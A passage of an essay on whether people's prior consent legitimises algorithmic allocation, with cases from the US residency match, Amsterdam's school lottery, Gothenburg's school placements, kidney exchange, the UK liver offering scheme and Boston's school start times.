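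For *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), Roth and Elliott Peranson reran the match using the lists from several earlier years. They found that the choice of proposing side would have changed the jobs of only about one applicant in a thousand. Applicants list only a few of the many programmes, so there are few possible stable matchings.

Few people had therefore missed out on a better job under the old design, but that did not justify keeping it. Applicants had agreed to a procedure that resolved every remaining conflict in favour of their employers, and most of them probably did not know that another design was possible. The redesign applied only to future matches.

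### A lawsuit over pay

In May 2002 Paul Jung and two other doctors sued the NRMP, the Association of American Medical Colleges and a group of hospitals and medical schools. In *Jung v. AAMC* they claimed that the hospitals had violated antitrust law by agreeing to use the match and by sharing salary information, and that this reduced competition for residents and kept their pay low. A doctor who receives one job and must accept it cannot use a rival offer to ask for more money. The doctors did not claim that the algorithm had malfunctioned or that they had never agreed to it.

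Prior consent is a poor answer to this complaint. Every applicant signed the agreement, but the employers had set its terms among themselves. Antitrust law exists partly because a person facing such a group can only accept its terms or leave the market.

It is less clear that the match lowers pay. Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin argued in *Matching and Price Competition* (2006) that pay would be lower if hospitals had to set one salary for a post before they knew who would fill it. But Muriel Niederle and Roth (2003) found no difference in pay for medical fellowships, a later stage of training, between specialties that used a match and those that did not. This comparison might miss any effect of the residency match on pay throughout teaching hospitals.

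The court allowed the main claim to proceed in February 2004. Two months later Congress added a section to a pensions law. Under that section, running or joining a medical residency match does not violate antitrust law, and the match cannot be used as evidence in federal antitrust cases. The exemption does not cover agreements between programmes to fix pay. The judge dismissed the doctors' case that August, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal.

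The House Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry into the exemption in March 2025 by writing to the NRMP and other medical organizations, and its antitrust subcommittee held a hearing in May. Neither step changed the law. If Congress repealed the exemption, hospitals would have to defend the match by its effects on competition, and the agreements applicants signed would do little to help the hospitals' case.

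### What Amsterdam's parents signed

About 7,500 children start secondary school in Amsterdam each year. In 2015 OSVO, the association of the city's secondary school boards, introduced deferred acceptance. Some pupils had priority at a school, for instance because an older sibling went there. The computer ranked the rest by lottery, drawing a separate number for each pupil at each school.

The *Kernprocedure 2014 2015*, the rulebook for that year's admissions, required parents to sign their child's list of schools and a declaration that they accepted the lottery and matching. It stated that pupils could not trade schools after the final result, because the algorithm could give everyone equal chances only if trading was impossible. A notary ran the draw, and OSVO had arranged an independent check of the software.

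Parents therefore had notice of the ban, but they had little choice about signing. Schools, however, were legally free to stay out of such a system, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2015), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. A family that disliked its result could give up the place and try a school that still had room. An earlier lawsuit against Amsterdam's school lottery had also failed. Noorlander and Kanters (2011) report in *Kroniek* that the judge held that Dutch law gives no right to free choice of school.

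Of the 7,510 pupils, 1,949 did not get their first choice. *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2015) calculates that as many as 739 of them could have moved to a school they preferred by trading places in pairs or larger circles. These trades would have given 614 more pupils their first choice without moving anyone to a school they liked less.

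This was hard to reconcile with how OSVO described the algorithm. Six days after the draw, OSVO wrote in a press release, *matching van leerlingen groep 8 voor leerjaar 1 VO 2015/2016* (2015), that the outcome should place as many pupils as possible as high as possible on their lists. An optimizer with that objective would have made the trades. But according to the rulebook, deferred acceptance had been chosen to make it unlikely that a pupil would end up very far down their list. Parents who had signed on the basis of the rulebook got roughly what they had been promised.

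A few families could object that the procedure had not been followed, without questioning the ban on trading. According to *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam* (2015), a position paper by a group of parents, staff had entered 50 children incorrectly in the registration system.

### Why two pupils may not swap

Gautier and colleagues explain the ban with an example of three pupils, Henk, Piet and Kees, and three schools with one place each. The numbers in brackets are the pupils' positions in each school's lottery.

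| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henk | A (3) | B (2) | C (1) |
| Piet | A (2) | C (3) | B (1) |
| Kees | B (3) | A (1) | C (2) |

1. Henk and Piet try for school A, and Kees tries for B. Piet has the better number at A, so Henk moves on to B.
2. Henk has a better number at B than Kees, who moves on to A.
3. Kees has a better number at A than Piet, who moves on to C, where there is room.

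Henk ends up at B, Piet at C and Kees at A, so all three get their second choice. Henk and Kees would now like to swap, which would give both their first choice. But Piet also wanted A, and he had a better lottery number there than Henk. He has no complaint about losing the place to Kees, whose number was better than his, but he would have one if the swap gave it to Henk.

Swapping would also reward dishonest lists. Suppose Piet knows that swaps will be possible and falsely lists B as his second choice. Kees still displaces him from A, but Piet now moves to B, where he has the best number, and Henk has to go to C, his last choice. Piet then swaps with Kees and gets into A, his first choice. If swaps weren't allowed, the lie would have left Piet at B, the school he likes least. Few families would trade for a place at an unpopular school, so families would have reason to fill their lists with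 popular schools whether they liked them or not.

### The court's answer

More than 30 parents sued OSVO. They asked the court to treat 2015 as a trial year, allow trades and apply the ban from 2016. The Amsterdam court ruled against them that summer. The judge found that the rules had been clear, that trading would harm pupils who were higher on the schools' waiting lists, and that allowing it would make the system unusable in future.

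The swap harms pupils on the waiting lists less than it seems. If Kees left A for some other reason, the place would go to Piet. But Kees will not leave A unless he gets B, so banning the swap does not get Piet into A. The ban only spares Piet from seeing Henk get in with a worse number.

In the residency match, a hospital that ranks one doctor above another wants that doctor more, but no one at school A has any reason to prefer Piet to Henk. Piet has a better claim only because everyone was subject to the same lottery and he drew a better number. By swapping, Henk and Kees would use the places the lottery gave them to get around its ranking of Piet above Henk. That is a fair objection to the swap, but some people will think it too weak to justify keeping two children out of the schools they wanted when Piet would be no worse off.

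The parents had a good answer to the argument about dishonest lists. Families had already submitted their lists in the belief that trades were impossible, so allowing trades in 2015 could not have affected them. With trades, about 82 per cent of pupils would have had their first choice instead of 74 per cent. The danger was that families would expect a court to lift the ban again the next year if enough people regretted it, and would no longer fill in their lists honestly.

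For 2016, OSVO switched to an algorithm that leaves pupils almost nothing to trade, so a single exception might have done little damage. The judge could not have known this would happen, and as late as October OSVO was planning to abandon matching for most pupils.

OSVO had also argued that private trading would favour the strongest. Well-connected parents would presumably find partners more easily, and some might offer money. This objection would not apply if a computer arranged the trades, as the economists' program did to calculate how many were possible. The computer would still have to select between pupils who wanted the same partner.

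OSVO offered unhappy parents one other route, a committee of five that could hear individual families and advise the school boards. Under OSVO's *Reglement Onafhankelijk Commissie Matching Amsterdam*, the boards made the final decision and had to give reasons if they did not follow the committee's advice.

### One lottery number instead of many

The algorithm could also give each pupil a single number that counts at every school. If nobody has priority, this is the same as letting pupils choose from the remaining places in the order of their numbers. No one would then want to trade with a pupil who chose later, because they could have taken that pupil's place. Pupils still do best by ranking schools honestly, but a pupil with a bad number has it at every school.

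In the three-pupil example, Henk, Piet and Kees can choose in six different orders. In five of them two pupils get their first choice, and in the sixth only one does. But in three of the six somebody ends up with their last choice, which happened to no one in the draw above.

Gautier and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times on the lists Amsterdam's pupils had submitted, drawing new lottery numbers each time. The averages were as follows.

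| Result | Separate number for each school | One number per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| One of top three | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| One of top five | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Random placement after the list ran out | 0.9% | 1.6% |

With a single number, about 630 more pupils would get their first choice and about 80 more would end up outside their top five. The effect was much larger among pupils whose primary schools had recommended the pre-university track. The share of these pupils who got their first choice rose from 62.1 to 80.5 per cent, and the share placed at random rose from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent.

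A family could reasonably prefer either version before the draw. Separate numbers suit a child who mainly wants to avoid a bad school, while one number suits a child who cares most about getting into their favourite. Neither version could have satisfied everyone, because the popular schools were 998 places short. By the position paper's calculation, at most 87 per cent of pupils could have had their first choice in 2015.

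In October 2015 OSVO announced that it would go back to separate school lotteries, followed by a match for the roughly 500 pupils who lost. The parents behind the position paper petitioned instead for a match with one lottery number per pupil, and had 1,200 signatures by 11 November. A broad majority of the city council also wanted this, and OSVO changed its mind later that month. *Eerste analyse matching en loting voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2016* (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2016) confirms that the 2016 match used one number per pupil.

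These parents had more influence over the 2016 rule than anyone had gained by signing a form in 2015. They knew how each version worked and what results it had produced from real lists, but nobody knew the next year's lottery numbers. The council's support also gave the rule some of the democratic authorization that Stone and Mittelstadt propose for systems people cannot refuse.

In a 2015 study, de Haan and colleagues asked pupils to give points to schools and found that a majority could expect more points under the old system than under either version of deferred acceptance. However, the average was highest under the version with one lottery number per pupil, and pupils from disadvantaged neighbourhoods benefited most from the change. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (De Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, attributes the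 old system's lower average to mistakes that pupils made when they chose strategically.

OSVO has kept adjusting the rules. It limited priority to a pupil's first choice and added a guarantee of placement. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek (2020) write in *Suggesties voor aanpassingen* that these changes again give families some reason to choose strategically. The *Procesbeschrijving Kernprocedure Overstap PO-VO Amsterdam 2023* includes an extra step to reduce the main weakness of using one lottery number per pupil, which is that some pupils end up at the schools they ranked last.

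### How the losers fared

Parents who complained about the match often said that missing the first choice would harm their child. The lottery lets researchers test this, because chance alone separates winners from losers who submitted the same list and had the same priority. Ketel, Oosterbeek and colleagues (2023), in *The (un)importance of school assignment*, followed pupils on the pre-university track who entered the match between 2015 and 2020. They combined official records with a classroom survey, which 82 per cent of these pupils answered.

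The losers went to schools with less experienced teachers and with classmates who had scored lower on the primary school exit test, but they were as likely as the winners to be in the expected year, to graduate on time and to go to university. The survey also found no harm to their friendships, behaviour or satisfaction with school. In the first year, losers were 18 percentage points more likely to say they would rather have gone to another school. The gap was about 10 points in the second year and was no longer statistically significant by the fifth.

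These results weaken the claim that losing the lottery did lasting damage, at least on this track. They don't show that the children were wrong to want another school, since a child can do well at a second choice and still have had good reasons to prefer the first. The study also didn't measure whether families thought the procedure was fair, and pupils may stop regretting a result without coming to see it as legitimate. A satisfaction survey could address that more directly. The research firm Dialogic has carried one out for the foundation responsible for the match, but *Satisfaction survey central lottery and matching for secondary education in Amsterdam* (2025) announces it without giving results.

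### Gothenburg's straight lines

The parents who sued in Amsterdam accepted that the program had followed the rules, but the software used in Gothenburg, Sweden, did not follow its city's rules. Swedish law protects a child's claim to a school near home, and in 2020 Gothenburg used software to assign places on that basis. The software should have used travel distance, but it measured in a straight line. A wide river runs through Gothenburg, so a school that looked close on the map could be a long journey away, and the city placed hundreds of children in schools far from home.

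Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose son was one of these children, challenged the placements in court. The city answered that the software had only supported its officials' decisions. The court required Kronblad to prove that the system was unlawful, and she lost.

A Gothenburg parent could accept the distance rule and object only that nobody had applied it. The natural remedy was to correct the measurement and run the program again, whereas a rerun in Amsterdam would only have produced new winners and losers. But a family first has to show that something went wrong. The economists who had helped develop Amsterdam's system had every pupil's list and published a count of the trades it had failed to make, while Kronblad had to make her case in Gothenburg without access to the code.

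## Kidney exchange and liver allocation

A doctor who backs out of a residency match can be barred from the next one, but someone who has promised a kidney can change their mind on the morning of the operation, and no court will order the surgery. Kidney exchanges use an optimizer to plan trades between donors, and because they can't enforce the donors' promises, they rely on the order and timing of the operations to guard against donors backing out. The UK also uses an optimizer to decide which patients are offered livers from dead donors. The patients it ranks have made no promise, and few of them could get a liver any other way.

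### How an exchange finds its trades

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give one but whose blood type or tissue does not match. An exchange lets these patient-donor pairs trade donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard model as a graph. Each pair is a point, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. In a closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, every donor gives one kidney and every patient receives one.

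Suppose five patients have joined, each with a donor.

| Patient | Patients their donor could give to |
|---|---|
| Farah | George |
| George | Farah, Hana |
| Hana | Ivan |
| Ivan | Hana, Joyce |
| Joyce | Ivan, Farah |

Exchanges usually limit a cycle to two, three or four pairs. With a limit of three, this pool has only three possible trades: Farah with George, Hana with Ivan, and Ivan with Joyce. All five could trade in one cycle, with Farah's donor giving to George, George's to Hana, Hana's to Ivan, Ivan's to Joyce and Joyce's to Farah, but that exceeds the limit.

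An integer program gives each permitted cycle a variable x, which is 1 if the trade goes ahead and 0 if it does not. If every transplant counts equally, the program maximizes

2x(Farah–George) + 2x(Hana–Ivan) + 2x(Ivan–Joyce)

subject to x(Hana–Ivan) + x(Ivan–Joyce) ≤ 1, because Ivan's donor can give only one kidney. The highest possible total is four transplants, and there are two ways to reach it. Farah, George and Ivan receive kidneys in both solutions. Hana gets the fourth kidney in one and Joyce gets it in the other.

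When the only objective is to produce as many transplants as possible, the choice between Hana and Joyce depends on technical details of the software. Both women agreed to a procedure with that objective, and the procedure achieved it, but their agreement doesn't explain why Joyce was left out rather than Hana.

Most exchanges therefore weight transplants, and a committee often sets the weights in an opaque and ad hoc way, according to Freedman and colleagues. If a transplant for Hana counts as 1.1 and the others as 1, her solution wins by 4.1 to 4. A small weight like this only breaks a tie, but a large one can reduce the number of transplants. If a transplant for one patient counted as 3.5, the program would choose a two-way trade that included her over a three-way trade that did not, and one fewer person would get a kidney.

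### Why the operations happen at the same time

Suppose George's donor gives a kidney to Farah on Monday, and Farah's donor is due to give one to George on Tuesday. If Farah's donor withdraws overnight, George is worse off than if he had never joined the exchange, because he still needs a kidney and his own donor can't donate another.

The deposits and bonds that could hold a party to the violin sale are unsuitable here. A penalty large enough to keep Farah's donor in the trade would pressure someone into an operation that does them no medical good, and a donor's consent has to remain free until the surgery. Instead, surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Either donor can still refuse on the day, but then neither operation goes ahead and both pairs are left as they were before the trade.

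Kidney exchanges limit the length of a cycle partly because all its operations happen at once. A three-way trade requires six operations, and a five-way trade would require ten. Long cycles are also more likely to fail. If each transplant in a three-way trade had an 80 per cent chance of proving feasible, independently of the others, all three would be feasible only about half the time.

A donor with no particular patient in mind can start a chain of transplants. Suppose Nora offers a kidney to anyone who needs it, and it suits Joyce. Joyce's donor can then give to Farah, Farah's to George, George's to Hana, Hana's to Ivan, and Ivan's to somebody on the general waiting list. All five patients and a sixth person receive kidneys. The *European Guideline for the Management of Kidney Transplant Patients With HLA Antibodies* points out that with such a donor, the exchange doesn't have to form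 a closed loop, which is especially hard to arrange for patients with blood type O and those whose antibodies react to most kidneys.

In a chain, each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If Farah's donor withdraws after Farah's transplant, George, Hana and Ivan don't get the kidneys they were expecting, but their donors still have both kidneys and can enter another trade. Hospitals can therefore spread a chain over months.

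George still has a valid complaint against Farah's donor, who accepted the benefit of the agreement and then broke it. The exchange offers George no remedy, because any effective remedy would have to force or frighten someone into surgery. It only ensures that the broken promise leaves him no worse off than before he joined.

Donors seem to keep their promises fairly well. *Increasing transplantability in Brazil*, a review article, describes a 2017 analysis of transplants that the National Kidney Registry arranged in the United States between 2008 and 2016. Few chains broke, and most breaks happened because a donor turned out to be medically unfit, so an enforceable contract would have prevented few of them. The broken chains still produced 4.8 transplants on average, against 4.6 for the others.

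Many more trades fail before anyone operates, because a late test shows that a donor and patient are incompatible or because a surgeon rejects the kidney. Freedman and colleagues assumed in their simulations that half of the planned matches would go ahead.

### Hospitals that keep their easy pairs

Hospitals can also undermine an exchange by withholding pairs from it. Suppose a hospital has two pairs who could trade with each other, but each could instead trade with a different hard-to-match pair elsewhere. Four patients can get kidneys if the hospital enters both pairs in the shared pool, but only its own two can if it arranges the trade itself. The hospital gains nothing by sharing, and its patients might miss out if the program chooses other pairs.

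*Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation*, an economic study of the National Health Service, notes that a centre may get fewer matches by pooling even when the total number of transplants rises, and considers this a particular problem where centres compete for funding in an internal market. If every hospital kept its easy-to-match pairs to itself, the pool would consist mostly of people who could not help one another. The hard-to-match patients would get little from a good procedure they had consented to, because their prospects depended on hospitals that had made no commitment.

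### Asking the public to break the tie

Freedman and colleagues wanted a less arbitrary way to choose between patients like Hana and Joyce, so they asked members of the public. They first had 100 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Eighty listed age among the characteristics to consider, though the question had given it as an example. The next most common answers were health habits such as diet and drug use (53) and general health (44). Only 18 people listed having dependents.

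The researchers then combined two versions of each of the top three characteristics into eight imaginary patients. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each should get a single available kidney. The researchers used these 8,092 choices to estimate a score pᵢ for each patient i, under a model in which a respondent prefers patient i to patient j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

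| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
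| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Nobody had been asked whether one patient with a high score should outweigh two with low scores. Freedman and colleagues therefore ran the integer program twice, first to find the largest possible number of transplants, then to maximize the total score among solutions with that many transplants.

In 20 simulations of five years each, this method and an ordinary program both found kidneys for about 62 per cent of pairs. The ordinary program served all eight types of patient about equally, but the new one served the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order was expected to make little difference, and according to the paper the order was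 what mattered.

A tie-breaking rule that nearly doubles one patient's chances relative to another's is a substantial part of the procedure. It also hides much disagreement. According to the scores, about 60 per cent of respondents would choose the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over the healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks. If the two tied, the program would choose the younger patient every time. A lottery would at least give the older one a chance in the next round. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, addresses this disagreement, and *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) examines whether people's answers are stable.

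It is also unclear whose agreement the survey represents. The respondents presumably chose before they needed a kidney, but they already knew their own ages, which averaged 37, and how much they drank. A preference for the young is easier to defend to a 70-year-old, who would have benefited from it at 30, than a penalty for drinking is to someone who drank before the rule existed. Freedman and colleagues present their surveys only as a proof of concept and write that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policy-makers and participants.

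### How the UK scores patients for a liver

A kidney patient can often wait on dialysis for years, but there is no equivalent machine for liver failure. The UK's liver transplant list had 781 patients at the end of March 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it.

Before 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain, a liver went to a transplant centre according to where the donor was, and the centre chose a patient by its own estimate of need. In November 2013 a working group began to compare other methods. Its task was to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the three aims under consideration:

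- Need gives the liver to the sickest patient.
- Utility gives it to whoever would live longest after the transplant.
- Benefit gives it to whoever would gain the most life from the transplant.

The group recommended allocating livers by benefit, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018. It covers livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, about half of all donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that officials discussed the principles at annual meetings with patient groups.

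When a liver becomes available and no higher-priority patient, such as someone whose liver has suddenly failed, needs it, the program estimates how long each suitable adult on the list would survive without a transplant and how long they would survive with this particular liver. The Transplant Benefit Score is the second estimate minus the first. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and any tumours, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If two scores are equal to five decimal places, the offer goes to the patient with the lower registration number. One liver in ten, chosen at random, goes instead to a separate list of patients with less common conditions, ranked by waiting time.

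### Why a five-year limit favours older patients

The score counts survival only up to five years because its designers lacked longer-term data. Comparing two imaginary patients' expected years of life makes the effect clear.

| Patient | Without transplant | With this liver | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 33 | 30 | 2 |
| Aged 62 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The real score averages over many possible lifespans, but the limit works the same way. The younger patient would gain 18 more years than the older one but still ranks second, because only 2 of her 30 extra years count.

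PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the predicted benefit of a transplant rose with age. Older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list could outscore many younger patients with very severe disease. Counting benefit only within five years can contribute to this result. Older patients may die sooner without a transplant, which raises their score, while much of younger patients' advantage after a transplant comes after the five years and isn't counted.

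The younger patient can make this complaint while accepting the scheme's aim. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the method should increase the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers. She would gain more life-years, so the score is wrong by that standard. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard for the right outcome and the procedure can fail to meet it.

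The patient groups also object to the aim itself, because a score based on survival ignores how bad life is on the waiting list. One patient quoted in the statement waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. Another had constant itching and could not sleep or hold down a job. A patient who is miserable but in no immediate danger gets a low score, and a longer time limit would only partly correct this.

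*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that researchers used simulations to compare allocation by need, utility and benefit with the old system, and found that benefit reduced deaths on the list and maximized years of life across the population. The patient groups accept that fewer people have died while waiting. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* adds that a benefit score can put patients with and without liver cancer on one scale, though it notes that some people are uneasy about basing treatment on predicted outcomes. These are good reasons to prefer benefit to the old system on average, but they do not show that the gains were fairly divided between young and old. A more accurate benefit score might also have kept most of the gains.

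### Changing the score

NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the score several times. It updated its estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Its monitoring report describes an "unexpected and untested change" in September 2019. Much like the families in Gothenburg, a patient who missed out on a liver because of an accidental change would have a complaint even if she fully accepted the published rule. But patients would struggle to discover such an error because they cannot calculate their own scores.

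In 2025 a formal review invited patients' views (British Liver Trust, *Your voice matters*, 2025), and it produced draft recommendations that September. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, describes the main ones in its response, *NLOS*. They were that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, that its measure of need should include quality of life, that patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and that there should be a tool for calculating scores. The charity also complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

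The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to have co-written Attia's 2024 study, which criticized the score he is now helping to replace. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the benefit score, with age as one of its inputs.

### Consent when there is no other liver

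Kidney patients in an exchange can turn down a trade and stay on the ordinary waiting list, and their donors can refuse at any point. A liver patient who rejects the national scheme has few good alternatives. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a local centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members, but they carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure. Living people can give part of a liver, but this is rare. A national team set up in June 2024 to expand such transplants between adults had helped with eight by the end of 2025, and its cases made up a third of all living-donor liver transplants that year.

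By Stone and Mittelstadt's test, a patient with no reasonable alternative does not join the list voluntarily. Her signature still permits surgeons to operate on her, and she can refuse a liver she thinks too risky, but her signature does not authorize the ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant would rank her the same way whatever she thought of the score, and it could change the score without asking her. People already on the list in 2018 learned about the new scheme from a letter, according to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*.

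The consultation with patient groups is a better source of authority than those signatures, but it has limits too. Many people on the list today were healthy in 2014, when the working group chose benefit, so they had no reason to take part. Even a well-represented group of patients could not consent on behalf of the members who would lose out.

"You agreed to the scheme" is therefore a poor answer when the 30-year-old asks why the liver went to someone else. There are too few livers, so missing one does not show that anyone wronged her. But NHS Blood and Transplant must be able to tell her why benefit is a fair aim, why the score is a reasonable measure of it, and how she can check that the program used the right data about her. The score calculator and the appeals process would help her check the data, but the five-year limit makes it harder to justify the score as a measure of benefit.

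Patients who cannot leave an allocation system can still argue for a different rule. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children in the UK would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors. Children had been behind adults in the queue for those hearts and had waited five times as long. Doctors and families had pressed for the change, which was due to take effect the following week.

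## Boston's school hours and England's 2020 grades

Patients who objected to the UK's liver score have waited years for a new one, but Boston's public schools withdrew a computer-generated timetable fifteen days after publishing it in December 2017. In August 2020, England abandoned the A-level grades produced by a statistical model, four days after pupils received them. In both Boston and England, officials had asked the public beforehand what the algorithm should achieve and found considerable support for their aims.

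### What Boston wanted from a new timetable

Boston staggers its school hours so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. A 1990 policy divided the schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which were to swap times every five years. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the district never enforced the swaps, and that most schools still had their 1990 times in 2017. About three-quarters of high school pupils started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. Some elementary schools had lengthened their day and were letting young children out at 4:10, so the children went home in the dark in winter.

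Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the committee that governs the schools, reports that 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered a survey about start times and more than 300 people came to 17 events. Respondents rated each start time from 1 to 7. They liked 8:00 to 8:30 best, but starting every school then would have required far more buses. At one large elementary school, every start time on the list had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

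Since it could not satisfy everyone's preferences, the district looked for aims that people shared. Bertsimas and his co-authors list four: start more high school pupils after 8:00, have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and put the money saved on buses into classrooms. The district also wanted to achieve these aims equitably.

On 6 December the Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, voted unanimously that future timetables should optimize for these criteria. Families learned their own schools' hours the next day.

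### How the program set the hours

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already won a competition to redesign the district's bus routes. Their routing program works in four steps:

1. It assigns each pupil to a bus stop within walking distance.
2. It links each school's stops into bus trips, and prepares several alternative sets of trips for the school.
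3. It picks one set for each school, choosing them together so that buses can go on from one school to the next.
4. It strings the trips into a day's work for each bus.

The program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the district's manual routes. The district cautiously took 50 buses off the road in 2017 and saved about $5 million a year.

Choosing the start times is harder because every combination needs its own bus routes, and 125 schools with three possible times can have about 4 × 10⁵⁹ timetables. The researchers therefore used two kinds of penalty to estimate how bad a timetable would be. The first measures how undesirable a time is for a single school, such as 7:30 for a high school. The second measures how hard it is for the same buses to serve a pair of schools at their assigned times. The program weights each aim by its importance, adds up the penalties for all schools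 and all pairs of schools, and looks for the timetable with the lowest total.

The algorithm cannot check every timetable, so it starts with one, picks a few schools at random and finds the best times for them while the other schools' times stay fixed. It repeats this with new groups of schools until the timetable stops improving. The researchers tried tens of thousands of trade-offs between the aims, and the district chose among the results.

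To see what the aims imply, suppose that an elementary school's day lasts six hours and forty minutes, and that one bus can serve both it and a high school if they start an hour apart.

| High school starts | Elementary school starts | Buses needed | Teenagers start after 8:00? | Young children out by 4:00? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | 8:30 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 8:30 | 8:30 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 8:30 | 9:30 | 1 | Yes | No |
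| 8:30 | 7:30 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last timetable helps the teenagers, gets the young children home before dark and saves a bus. It also makes the young children start at 7:30. None of the four aims covered how early young children had to start, or how much a school's hours changed from one year to the next.

Boston's school district forecast that the full timetable would raise the share of secondary pupils starting after 8:00 from 27 to 94 per cent and cut the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the plan would also have saved $12 million a year. But it would have changed the hours of 84 per cent of schools. The median change was an hour, and 17 schools, most of them for younger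 children, would have opened at least two hours earlier.

### Fifteen days in December

Roy Karp, one of the parents who objected, had a three-year-old daughter with chronic lung disease who went to school with a nurse. The family took almost two hours to leave the house. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* reported that her school, the Henderson, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Another father, an attorney, faced a school day that ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10.

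Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. Parents filled a committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms", and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. Parents at the Joyce Kilmer school told NBC Boston that they were unhappy too, because their school had kept its 9:30 start.

On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, cancelled the new hours. In his letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he defended the policy's goals but admitted that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The program's objectives did not include avoiding disruption. Chang left the job six months later, and the old hours stayed.

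### Why the plan collapsed

One explanation is that people had approved the goals without seeing how those goals would affect their own children. Few parents had understood that starting high schools later meant starting elementary schools earlier, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). In the Bay State Banner, a local newspaper, a parents' and students' alliance acknowledged that most parents at the district's meetings had favoured later start times for high schools, but said nobody had asked them about earlier ones for elementary schools.

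Parents were angry partly because the new times surprised them, and partly because the district had asked which times they preferred and then gone against their answers. Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* reports that elementary school parents had generally wanted later starts, while high school parents preferred 8:00 or earlier. A parent who had filled in the survey could reasonably feel that answering had made no difference.

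Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018) that if people had understood what the algorithm was optimizing, they would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. They might have, but Dworkin said that this kind of hypothetical agreement could not bind anyone. A parent could also think the plan was better for the city and still have no one to collect a five-year-old at 1:55.

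Ito had first blamed the officials. On the day of the withdrawal, the Globe published an article that Ito had signed with a civil liberties campaigner, under a headline against blaming the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. The officials were mostly responsible, since the district chose the aims and the weights, and the program found a timetable that served them well. The program's design also mattered, because the researchers, as Ito later learned, could have added limits to rule out the most extreme hours, such as a school day that ended at 1:30.

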